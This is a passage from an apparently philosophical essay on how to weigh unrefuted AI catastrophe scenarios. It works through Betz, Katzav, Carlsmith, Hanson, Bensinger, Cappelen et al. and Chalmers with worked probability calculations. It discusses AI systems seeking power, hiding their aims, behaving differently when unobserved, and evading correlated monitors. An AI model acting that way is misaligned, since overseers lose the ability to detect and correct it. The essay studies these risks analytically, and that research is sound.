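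He also argued from precaution. If governments should guard against serious harm before scientists have proved that it will occur, a method that leaves out unproven catastrophes defeats the purpose. Curry says she is "no fan" of the precautionary principle, but she accepts this argument and wants scientists to describe the worst case that is "barely feasible". The argument does not make any particular catastrophe more likely, because it draws a conclusion about which scenarios to list from a rule about how to act.

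Modal falsificationism has the opposite weakness. It admits too much. Nothing we know rules out that people will lose control of AI on the second Tuesday of March 2034, or that they will lose it and get it back eleven times. Nothing rules out that they will keep control throughout, either, so the loss-of-control scenario and its denial both qualify. Vague scenarios also qualify more easily because they contain less that background knowledge could contradict.

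Scientists who use the inductivist method will therefore miss some real dangers, while those who use the permissive one will have to search for real dangers among many invented ones. Betz (2010) argues in *What's the worst case?* that this dilemma arises because both methods sort scenarios into only two groups, the possible and the impossible.

### Betz's grades of possibility

Betz avoids this problem by using more than two groups. A verified possibility is a scenario that has been shown to be consistent with background knowledge, and a falsified one has been shown to be false given that knowledge. Scenarios that somebody has described, but nobody has verified or falsified, are merely articulated. According to a note in Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), calling a scenario "verified" means only that it could be true given what we know, not that it will come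 true.

A story in which people lost control of AI in 2015 is falsified. The scenario for 2035 is at least articulated. To promote it to a verified possibility, its defenders would have to show that its assumptions A, B and C are jointly consistent with what we know. Checking each assumption separately wouldn't be enough. For example, an unopened letter might contain a job offer and might contain a rejection, but it doesn't follow that it might contain both.

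Building a computer model in which people lose control is not enough to show that this could happen. Betz points out that a model's result is a verified possibility only if the model's assumptions are consistent with what we know, and most models rely on simplifications that we know to be false. He suggests in *VARIETIES OF POSSIBILITY* (2009) that simulations may sometimes be more useful for inventing scenarios than for strictly establishing that they are possible. A simulation of AI progress might alert people to a route that nobody had considered without showing that the route is possible.

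The grades let scientists tell a government about a merely articulated danger without giving it the same standing as one they have verified. They do not measure probability, since a verified possibility can be very improbable and a merely articulated one may turn out to be the most likely future. The list also cannot include possibilities that nobody has articulated.

### Katzav's stricter test

A merely articulated scenario may reflect only our ignorance. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, gives the example of an imaginary six-year-old who suspects that a neighbor of the same age has hacked an offline Minecraft world. The neighbor supposedly improves the graphics every night while the computer is off, and the world returns to normal whenever the family looks. The child doesn't know enough about computers to rule this out, but it would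 still be a mistake to call it a possibility that the child should plan for, because the child could invent any number of equally good stories and probably none of them describes something that could happen.

Katzav therefore proposes that a claim is epistemically possible if and only if two conditions hold:

1. We don't know that it is false.
2. It is consistent with what we know, at least roughly, about "the basic way things are" in the field concerned.

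He uses "the basic way things are" to mean the circumstances in that field together with its laws or mechanisms. To meet the second condition, we have to show how something like those circumstances and mechanisms could cause the claimed event, which the child can't do for the midnight hacker.

He has two reasons for being this strict. If we take seriously everything we can't rule out, we will have too many possibilities to reason about before we must decide. Our decisions will also be unreliable, because we will spend effort preparing for things the world cannot produce.

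In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav (2023) thinks that Betz asks too much in requiring consistency with everything we know. He explains that even the most thorough climate studies use only part of the relevant evidence, so advice to governments would stall if scientists had to check a prediction against all of it. His own test is less strict than Betz's verification but stricter than mere articulation.

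One example is the hypothesis that carbon dioxide from human activity may delay the next ice age. In the 1970s and 1980s, nobody could have refuted a claim that the delay would last, say, 30,000 years, but Katzav thinks it would have been unwise to take any such figure seriously in practice, because the estimates came from models that were far too simple. Climate scientists accepted the delay as a possibility only when better models, which represented the climate system in three dimensions and over time, began to produce it.

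Katzav's test requires defenders of the loss-of-control scenario to show more than that nobody can rule it out. They have to show how something like present training methods could produce systems with unintended aims, and how companies and governments like ours could become unable to correct those systems. Hopster's realistic possibilities need similar support. Defenders may be able to support the general claim this way but still have no grounds for the date. "By 2035" would then be like the 30,000 years, a precise figure that has no support even though nobody can refute it.

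A critic could object that we know too little about future AI to describe its mechanisms even approximately. If so, the optimist's scenario fails Katzav's test as well, because a future in which people keep control also needs mechanisms to bring it about. We would then learn from the test that we are ignorant about both scenarios, which is more informative than calling both possible.

### Why not simply use probabilities?

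Betz and Katzav talk about possibility because they think scientists often can't reliably estimate probabilities. Katzav compares two dangers that people might both call unlikely. Supervolcanoes erupt rarely, and we know roughly how rarely, so we can reasonably give a low probability to an eruption by 2100. Tall ice cliffs in Antarctica might collapse one after another and raise the sea substantially by 2100, but the evidence is thin and conflicting, and scientists don't yet know whether this could happen. Giving both events the same low probability would hide how much less we know about the ice cliffs. The loss-of-control scenario seems much more like the ice cliffs than the supervolcano.

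*Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* (2023), by Corey Dethier, opposes this view. By Katzav's account, Dethier argues that a simplified model can still be reliable, and that people who refuse to give probabilities say nothing about extreme outcomes, where we most need advice. Katzav replies that he does not object to simplification as such. His example is a system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. Around 2010, the leading climate models could simulate its collapse this century only by adding about ten times the best estimates of the fresh water that caused past collapses. Nobody knew how far this flaw distorted the models' predictions, so a probability based on them would have been wrong by an unknown amount.

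Katzav is right that a number can conceal how little we know. But a government that has to divide a budget between the risks from ice cliffs and volcanoes will compare their likelihoods somehow, and writing down a wide range, such as the earlier 0.015 to 0.34 for the loss-of-control scenario, at least lets others challenge the comparison. The numbers below have a similarly limited use. Even without exact figures, they show how the support a scenario gains from surviving tests depends on the tests.

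### What survival is worth

Suppose that if a claim were false, somebody would have refuted it by now with probability r. Suppose also that nobody ever refutes a true claim. The probability that the claim is still unrefuted is then 1 if it is true and 1 − r if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, so by Bayes' rule:

new odds = prior odds × 1 / (1 − r)

The table applies this to two scenarios, one with a prior probability of 0.12 and another with a prior probability of 0.01.

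| r | Odds multiplied by | 0.12 becomes | 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Survival doesn't change either scenario's probability when r is 0. When r is 0.9, survival makes the first scenario more likely than not, but the second remains improbable because its initial probability was so low. Popper demanded severe tests, which here means a high r, although he would not have accepted the probabilities on the right.

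To estimate r, we need to know how likely it is that someone has run a suitable test, and how likely that test was to expose a false claim. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, then r is only 0.3, and survival multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.4.

Repeating a test helps only if the repetitions can catch different errors. If three independent tests would each catch a false claim half the time, the claim has a 0.5³, or 0.125, chance of passing all three if it is false, so passing them multiplies the odds that it is true by 8. But suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a false claim is false in a way none of the available tests could detect. However many tests we run, the chance of catching a false claim can't rise above 0.5, and the odds can't more than double. A thousand tests of how AI systems behave under observation might be limited in this way if some systems behave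 differently when unobserved.

Miller's experiments show why we may also need to allow for mistaken refutations. If a false claim would have been refuted with probability r, and a true one wrongly refuted with probability f, then a claim's survival multiplies the odds that it is true by (1 − f) / (1 − r). With r at 0.9, raising f from 0 to 0.2 lowers this factor from 10 to 8. If critics are so hostile that they would announce a refutation equally often whether or not the claim was true, the factor is 1, and their failure to announce one is not evidence either way.

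Finally, the lack of a proof can also be evidence. Often a claim and its denial are both unrefuted, and each side treats this as a point in its favor. Suppose somebody would have proved the claim by now with probability s if it were true, and refuted it by now with probability r if it were false. Having neither a proof nor a refutation then multiplies the claim's odds by (1 − s) / (1 − r). When r and s are equal, the factor is 1, and the long stalemate favors neither side. For the loss-of-control scenario as a whole, r and s are both close to 0, since almost nothing that people could have observed by now would settle what happens by 2035.

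### When it is an argument from ignorance

To argue from ignorance is to conclude that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. The formula shows why this is a mistake and why some similar arguments are reasonable. If r is close to 0, the lack of a refutation is almost no evidence, and relying on it is arguing from ignorance. If r is high, the lack of a refutation is good evidence, as when a clear X-ray that would almost certainly show a fracture shows none.

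The sea-level report of 2001 is a clear case of the first kind. Suppose someone had argued that a very large rise was impossible because none of the models produced one. The models left out melting ice sheets, so they would not have produced a large rise from that source whether or not one was possible. So r was 0 for that danger, and the models' results gave no reason to dismiss it.

The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is a harder case. Before it opened, people worried that it might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group replied that there was no consistent physical theory in which such black holes would be stable and draw in matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he calls this argument fallacious because the right theory might be one that nobody had thought of. He is correct that the group had not proved the disaster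 impossible. But physicists had looked for such a theory, and they had some chance of finding one if it existed. If we put that chance at 0.9, their failure makes the odds that no such theory exists 10 times higher. The argument is therefore fairly good evidence, and its strength depends on how thoroughly they searched.

The same reasoning can favor one side of an AI dispute more than the other. A single system caught pursuing an aim that its developers didn't intend would refute the claim that today's systems have only intended aims. Refuting the opposite claim, that some of today's systems have unintended aims, would require checking every aim of every system. So if a long and competent search finds no system with an unintended aim, that is some evidence for the first claim, discounted for the chance that systems hide their aims. The lack of a refutation is almost no evidence for the opposite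 claim, because nobody would have managed to refute it even if it were false.

People who say that nobody has refuted the loss-of-control scenario often mean that its defenders have answered every objection so far. That may show that their argument is good, but it doesn't show that the scenario has survived a test. Finding or closing a gap in the argument doesn't show whether people will be able to correct AI systems in 2035.

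## Whether AI catastrophe or human survival needs the unlikely assumptions

People who expect an AI catastrophe and people who expect humanity to survive each say that the outcome the other expects depends on a long run of unlikely events. They can't both be right, because the probabilities of the two outcomes have to add up to one, but a writer can frame the question so that either outcome looks like the exception.

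### Catastrophe as a run of things that must happen

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the case for existential catastrophe into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gives each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones are true |
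|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would get them, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 0.80 |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 |
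| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 0.65 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

Multiplying the six gives about 0.05. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10%. Raising only the two lowest probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 would be enough to bring the product to 0.12.

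The 5% covers only catastrophes that happen by 2070 and by this route. Carlsmith says there are many other ways to worry about AI, so someone who accepted all six of his figures could still estimate a higher total risk.

Carlsmith's premises roughly match the loss-of-control scenario. The first two correspond to A (AI systems do most AI research) and together have a probability of 0.52. The next two correspond to B (the systems pursue unintended aims), at 0.26, and the fifth to C (people can no longer correct them), at 0.4. The sixth has no counterpart, because the scenario ends when people lose control and doesn't specify how bad that would be. The argument can also be divided differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates it with an extra precondition, that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

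The economist Robin Hanson has a different list in mind, and he finds the items on it unlikely. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a blog post from 2023, quotes his account of what the feared scenario requires:

- One small AI venture stumbles on an innovation so potent that its system goes from tiny to stronger than the rest of the world put together.
- No other venture gets to use the innovation in the meantime.
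- The system copes with the coordination problems that come with its sudden size.
- It is an agent with plans of its own and not just a tool.
- Its behavior, which suited its owners well in testing, has almost nothing to do with their goals afterward.
- The owners don't notice in time, because the growth is too fast or because the system hides its intentions.

Hanson also thinks that advances are rarely very sudden and rarely improve almost every ability, and that a single project rarely keeps a powerful advance secret for long. An advance with all three features should be rarer still.

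The post replies that a superintelligent system could build a productive economy from scratch and easily coordinate itself. A commenter, evidently Hanson, objects that the system becomes superintelligent only after its explosive growth, so its superintelligence can't explain why the owners missed the growth when it began. He is right about the order, which matters because each step's probability should be estimated given only the earlier steps.

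Another commenter gave a better answer, that developers at the time had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically halt training when a model developed them. Hanson replied that firms track their revenue in great detail and would investigate if customers left. The commenter doubted that a system planning a takeover would start by driving customers away.

Much of Hanson's list of assumptions doesn't affect Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith says he puts less weight than some writers on very rapid progress, self-improving AI systems, and one actor coming to dominate the world. The loss-of-control scenario doesn't need a secret innovation either. Many systems from many companies could spread through the economy over several years until nobody could correct them. Hanson responds to that version by arguing that competition keeps large organizations tolerable today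 and would do the same for AI-run ventures, as long as each was a small part of the world. His list makes the sudden catastrophe look improbable, but his case against the gradual one depends on a single comparison between AI systems and companies.

### Survival as a run of things that must go right

Rob Bensinger argues that a very good future with artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs more unlikely assumptions than disaster does. He uses AGI to mean systems that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people can. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, written in April 2023 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, he repeats Soares's claim that AI disasters are disjunctive. A disjunctive argument needs only one of several claims to be true, while a conjunctive argument needs all of them. Bensinger thinks many paths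 lead to disaster for every path that leads to a very good future.

He quotes Jack Rabuck, who had listened to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview Yudkowsky for four hours and thought the two men were talking past each other. In Rabuck's view, Patel believed that human extinction required many things to happen, and that preventing any one of them would save us, whereas Yudkowsky believed that human survival required many things to all happen.

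Bensinger doesn't think an outcome is unlikely just because it has many requirements. He notes that NASA has a high success rate with rockets, although a launch requires many things to go right at once. Such an outcome is likely if competent people have made each requirement likely. He is pessimistic about AI because he doubts that the individual steps will go right. For example, he thinks complex new software usually fails in ways its makers didn't expect.

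Yudkowsky makes a more general argument, which Bensinger reproduces in a note. The less we trust any argument about the future, he says, the more we should expect the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and almost no random arrangement has humans in it. He rightly offers this as an intuition pump and not a complete argument, since counting arrangements is no more reliable than counting assumptions. Most bricks that arrive at a building site end up in a house, even though almost no random arrangement of bricks is one, because builders decide where they go. The count would matter only if nobody was directing the outcome, and the two sides disagree about whether people will still be directing it.

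In the same exchange, Aryeh Englander asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure that his whole way of thinking about AI was right. Yudkowsky answered that if you have a specific theory that your rocket will explode, also being unsure how rockets work shouldn't make you expect a safe landing. Englander replied that some people think the rocket is the wrong comparison. Both points are sound, because Yudkowsky's concerns doubt about how rockets work, while Englander's concerns doubt about whether AI resembles a rocket, which does give some weight to theories with lower risks.

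A calculation shows how much that weight matters. Suppose the risk is 0.95 if the pessimist's theory is right and 0.1 if a rival theory is right. A pessimist who gives the favored theory a probability of 0.6 should put the overall risk at

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61

To get above 0.9, the pessimist would have to be about 94% sure of that theory.

The disjunctive case also depends on a run of claims. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for the argument laid out with premises and a conclusion, and Bensinger obliged with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. It says that, unless there are breakthroughs:

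- AGI systems that don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can.
- Such systems won't value human survival.
- Early ones will be capable enough to do it.

It adds that the necessary breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination very probably won't come in time. A further premise combines these four. Someone who gave each of the four a probability of 0.9, given the ones before it, would give all four together a probability of only about 0.66. Bensinger says that people expect ruin because of many lines of evidence, not a neat deduction, so a reader who rejects one premise hasn't refuted his whole case. But calling the case disjunctive doesn't remove the need to check the premises.

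### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that people who dismiss the risk rely on one of four stories. In the technical plateau story, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In the cultural plateau story, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us. In the oversight story, some systems have goals that would lead them to destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

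The three philosophers see problems with all four stories. They say that even if AI never greatly exceeds human intelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous enough to destroy us. A ban would have to overcome disagreement about the danger, and if one country stopped alone, its rivals would keep developing AI. A large accident might persuade governments to act, but they haven't systematically banned the devices that cause air pollution, which kills about 7 million people a year.

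Alignment requires only that AI systems be indifferent to us, but indifferent systems would still compete with people for resources and might resist control. If they left us alone, companies would go back to building systems they could use. Oversight depends on people and off-switches that sometimes fail, and even small risks of failure add up over time.

The chance that oversight eventually fails depends on the period considered. Cappelen and colleagues use "survival" to mean survival for a few thousand years. If oversight fails with a probability of 0.1% a year, it has about a 99% chance of lasting a decade but only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. A reader could therefore accept nearly everything they say about oversight and still worry little about the years up to 2035. Their definition of destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of the ability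 to make meaningful choices, but not the loss of political control alone. The loss-of-control scenario could therefore come true without humanity being destroyed in their sense.

"AI Survival Stories" treats its four stories of how humanity survives as layers of protection, any one of which would save us. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so the paper multiplies together the probability of each layer failing given that the earlier ones have failed. It does this calculation for several imaginary forecasters.

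| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.479 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.656 |

Two of their other figures are wrong. For a forecaster who gives every layer a chance between 0.05 and 0.25, they report a risk between roughly 24% and 81%, but 0.75⁴ is about 0.32, so the range starts at 32%. They also say that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but the optimist's probability of survival is 0.9999 and the pessimist's is 0.344, a difference of a factor of about three. The figure of 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's probability of destruction to the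 optimist's.

Neither slip affects their main conclusion, that the risk is probably at least 5%. They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance leaves a 20% chance that neither happens. To keep the risk under 5%, that person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work once extremely powerful systems exist. The arithmetic is right, but 75% is a demanding figure only for someone already convinced by their objections to alignment and oversight.

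Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that starting from survival stories puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. This is partly fair, since someone who says that everything will be fine is also making a forecast that rests on assumptions. But the burden of proof only determines who has to give reasons next, and moving it doesn't change how likely any outcome is. Optimists also don't have to choose one survival story. A doctor with four treatments, each with an even chance of working if the earlier ones fail, can be 94% confident that the patient will recover without knowing which treatment will work.

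### What changes when the framing changes

If any one layer is enough for survival, destruction is the conjunction, since all four layers must fail. Bensinger thinks that several things must all go right, which makes survival the conjunction. Suppose there are three independent safeguards, each with an even chance of holding. The chance of survival is 0.875 if one is enough and 0.125 if all three are necessary.

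Both descriptions can be partly right. Alignment alone might be enough to save us, but achieving it might require a dozen separate things to go right. To judge which side makes more unlikely assumptions, we therefore have to examine what each layer requires as well as count the layers.

A change of wording with no change of estimates makes no difference to the risk. Take a forecaster who is more skeptical than the one in the earlier examples, and who gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 if A is true, and C 0.3 if both are true. The probability of the catastrophe story is

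0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

The same forecaster can start from survival. People avoid this loss of control if AI systems don't come to do most AI research (0.5). They also avoid it if the systems do so but pursue only intended aims (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30), or if the systems pursue unintended aims but people can still correct them (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14). The three routes exclude one another, so

0.5 + 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.94

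The risk is still 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.06. Now suppose someone reads about survival stories, finds each of them shaky, and gives each of the three safeguards only a 0.2 chance of holding if the earlier ones have failed. The risk becomes 0.8³, or about 0.51. This person has raised A from 0.5 to 0.8, B from 0.4 to 0.8 and C from 0.3 to 0.8, and needs a reason for each change, such as not having considered how difficult a ban would be. If the estimates changed only because the question is now about how people survive, at least one set was careless.

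### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a probability of 50%, which comes to 1 in 64. Trump had passed four of them by March 2016, when Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* used the forecast as an example of bad reasoning. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%, and he won it that summer.

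Yudkowsky names three errors that make such estimates too low. People judge later stages without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the stages they list aren't necessary. They also avoid probabilities close to 1, so adding stages can push the total as low as a skeptic likes. The market price implied about 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, and he points out that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market behind them.

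The error about earlier stages is especially hard to avoid. If four surprising things have happened, our picture of the world was probably wrong, and we should think the fifth is more likely than we did before. Yudkowsky thinks people revise their views far less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

An example with two possible worlds shows the size of the effect. Suppose A, B and C each have a chance of 0.8 in a world where AI is hard to control and 0.2 in a world where it is easy, and that the steps don't otherwise affect one another. We think the two worlds equally likely. Each step then has an average chance of 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives

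0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

But the three steps all happen with probability 0.8³ in the hard world and 0.2³ in the easy one, so the true figure is

(0.512 + 0.008) / 2 = 0.26

The multiplication rule still works if each probability takes the earlier events into account. Once A has happened, the hard world has a probability of 0.8, so B's chance rises to 0.68. Once B has happened too, C's chance is about 0.76. Multiplying 0.5, 0.68 and 0.76 gives 0.26, more than twice what a forecaster would get without these adjustments.

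Pessimists can make the same mistake about survival. If survival requires three things to go right, and they are all likely in one world and all unlikely in another, the chance that all three go right is also 0.26, not 0.125. Dependence raises the chance that everything goes well, but also the chance that everything goes badly. It therefore raises the risk in the layered model, where survival needs only one success. Cappelen and colleagues' moderate optimist gets a risk of 0.0625 from four layers with even chances. If those chances were averages over two such worlds, the risk would be about 0.21.

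Defenders of long chains reply that the multiplication rule is a theorem, and that an outcome with many uncertain requirements is improbable. Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy" for this reason. The word lets a critic dismiss any estimate made in stages without saying which stage is wrong. One commenter passed on a report that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Silver's miss is also weak evidence against the method, since events with a 2% probability should happen one time in fifty, and Yudkowsky himself allowed that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy.

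Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in about thirty steps, of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman agreed that Yudkowsky had described "a way to screw up predictive modeling". Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether Kaufman had made the three errors. One found none of them obvious, while another thought he had probably not adjusted the later steps enough for success in the earlier ones. Kaufman had already made a shorter version, which left out the steps he thought almost certain to succeed and most of the allowance for unlisted problems.

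*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low answers to questions such as whether AI will take over, and its author was about 75% confident of being largely correct. If the claim is right, forecasters should adjust the product upward. The same adjustment would apply to Bensinger's chain of things that must go right, so it doesn't tell us which side is closer to the truth.

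### Listing the ways something could happen

An event tends to look less likely when it is split into stages and more likely when it is split into alternative routes. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged the same event as three separate causes (heart disease, cancer and other natural causes), and their averages added up to 73%. People gave more weight to causes that were named.

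A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed that people also miss what a list leaves out. Participants saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start and judged how likely each was. When the researchers removed several major reasons, participants should have moved all of the probability of those reasons to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it.

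Tversky called the detailed version of such a question "unpacked". Anyone who writes about the future of AI has to choose what to unpack. Readers will probably overestimate the risk if a book describes ten ways for AI to kill us and mentions survival in a sentence, and underestimate it if the book instead describes ten safeguards and barely mentions failure.

Cappelen and colleagues unpack survival into a list of stories and deliberately don't discuss how AI would destroy us. Judging by these experiments, the list alone should make readers more hopeful. But they also raise several objections to every item, so it is hard to guess whether the average reader will end up more or less hopeful. They mention that readers could add "other survival stories" to the calculation, but leave them to do it themselves. The car experiment suggests that few readers will allow enough for these. Giving unlisted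 stories a 0.2 chance of saving us when all four layers fail would cut the moderate optimist's risk from 0.0625 to 0.05.

A reader can partly correct for unpacking by listing the routes to catastrophe and to survival in similar detail, estimating the probability of each outcome separately from its list, and adding the two. If the total is 1.3, the reader has to lower some of the estimates and decide which ones are easiest to give up.

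### When "not refuted" turns into "likely"

One popular version of the catastrophe argument has four steps: people will build superintelligent AI, it will pursue long-term goals, we will fail to give it the goals we want, and it will then kill everyone or do something similarly bad. Its defenders say none of the steps is obviously false and suggest giving each a probability of 50%, which makes the risk about 6%.

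Showing that an assumption is not obviously false doesn't show that it is as likely as not, which requires an estimate of its probability. Plenty of claims that aren't obviously false have a probability of 0.1, and four steps at 0.1 each give a risk of 1 in 10,000. Someone who claims that each step is as likely as not has to give positive reasons for each one. Many people have tried to do so, and the strength of the argument depends on those reasons.

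*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* contains a similar mistake. Its author says he sees no reason for more than 90% confidence that AI progress will go at a survivable pace. If he means this to show that the risk is at least 10%, it is an argument from ignorance. The comment evidently by Hanson distinguishes the two criteria better than the post does. It says that a scenario is hard to take seriously if logical possibility is the only justification for "piling on several a priori unlikely assumptions". This principle is fair, but it counts against the post only if the assumptions are unlikely, and the post gives reasons to think several of them aren't.

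Skeptics can also conflate the two criteria. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI for unstated assumptions. Almost none discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Many assumed that consciousness or general intelligence would simply arrive with more computing power. The reviewers say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, so we can judge them only by how plausible they are. They conclude that the futures look more like "wishful worries" than plausible trajectories.

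Their complaint about unstated assumptions is a good one. If a paper predicts runaway growth and never mentions chip factories, its estimate probably leaves something out. But the missing conditions may still be likely. In the earlier example, counting the loss-of-control scenario's unstated assumptions lowered its probability only from 0.12 to about 0.09. To show that a scenario is implausible, a critic has to find a missing assumption that is unlikely. The review credits the philosopher David Thorstad with doing this. He argues that AI can't keep accelerating because chip makers are running into physical limits and research is becoming less productive.

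Bareis and colleagues searched only for scenarios in which AI goes out of control, so they have no comparable finding about forecasts of survival. Those forecasts have unstated assumptions too, such as that developers will keep testing their systems and that governments will still be able to stop them. The reviewers also left out blogs and books, where they acknowledge much of the debate takes place.

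Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls her objections "holes" in the argument. A hole means that a step lacks support, though the step may still be true. She also lists three separate reasons to expect superhuman AI systems to pursue goals: goal-directed systems would be economically valuable, training might produce them by accident, and a system with some goals might tend to become more consistent in pursuing them. If each reason would be enough by itself, a critic has to answer all three to remove the step's support.

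### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement would disappear if people forecast the same event. Carlsmith estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of destruction over thousands of years, and the running scenario concerns loss of control by 2035. If one forecaster gives 5% for one of these events and another gives 50% for a different one, they may not disagree at all.

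The next most useful evidence would show whether one safeguard catches what another misses. Suppose two monitoring methods each miss 10% of the AI systems that researchers have deliberately given a hidden aim. If the misses are independent, both methods will miss only 1% of the systems, and adding more methods will soon make survival look like the outcome that needs only one of several safeguards to work. If both miss the same systems, the combined miss rate is still 10%. Testing the methods separately can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to test them on the same systems and count how often they fail together.

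Hanson and his critics need evidence about warning time. He expects owners to notice a dangerous change while they can still stop it, and his critics expect the system to become too strong or too deceptive first. Records of how long developers take to discover unwanted behavior, and of how much more capable their systems become in the meantime, would be direct evidence about C. Hanson's position would be much more plausible if developers usually found such behavior within days while capabilities grew over months, and much less plausible if they usually found it only after deploying a stronger system.

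Evidence of this kind comes from today's systems, but the pessimists' main claim is about stronger ones. We can learn little from a system that can't yet deceive its testers about how they would cope with one that can. Optimists and pessimists could therefore agree on every measured failure rate and still disagree about how those rates will change as AI improves. To make progress, each side would have to predict how the rates will change with the next, more capable systems.

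## Whether continued AI progress is the forecast that assumes least

People who expect AI to keep improving often say that they are hardly assuming anything. They argue that AI has improved for years, so a plateau is the special assumption, and anyone who predicts one has to say what will cause it. Much of the loss-of-control scenario depends on this argument, because AI systems are unlikely to do most AI research by 2035 if they stop improving next year.

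"Continued progress" can mean that AI will get somewhat better, that it will keep improving at the present rate, or that it will improve faster and faster as AI systems take over the research. A reason to believe the first may not be a reason to believe the others. The third needs the most support, and philosophers have examined it most closely.

### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

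In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would build a better one, which would do the same. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument with premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

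1. Somebody will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise, where defeaters are certain kinds of obstacle that he defines separately.

He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so we should eventually be able to copy how it works closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. He admits that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly hard, and that the failure of earlier optimistic predictions should make us more cautious.

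The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as a learning algorithm, improving it should give them AI+. With some other methods, improvement wouldn't lead to greater intelligence. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that getting better at it wouldn't produce geniuses. A more accurate copy of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent either, though he thinks copied brains would help researchers find a method they could improve.

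Chalmers's third premise relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that machines' skill at designing intelligent machines grows in proportion to their intelligence. If each machine builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also considers gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so we couldn't tell from the first step which one we were in.

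Chalmers adds that the argument depends on how we measure intelligence. If it succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.

### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

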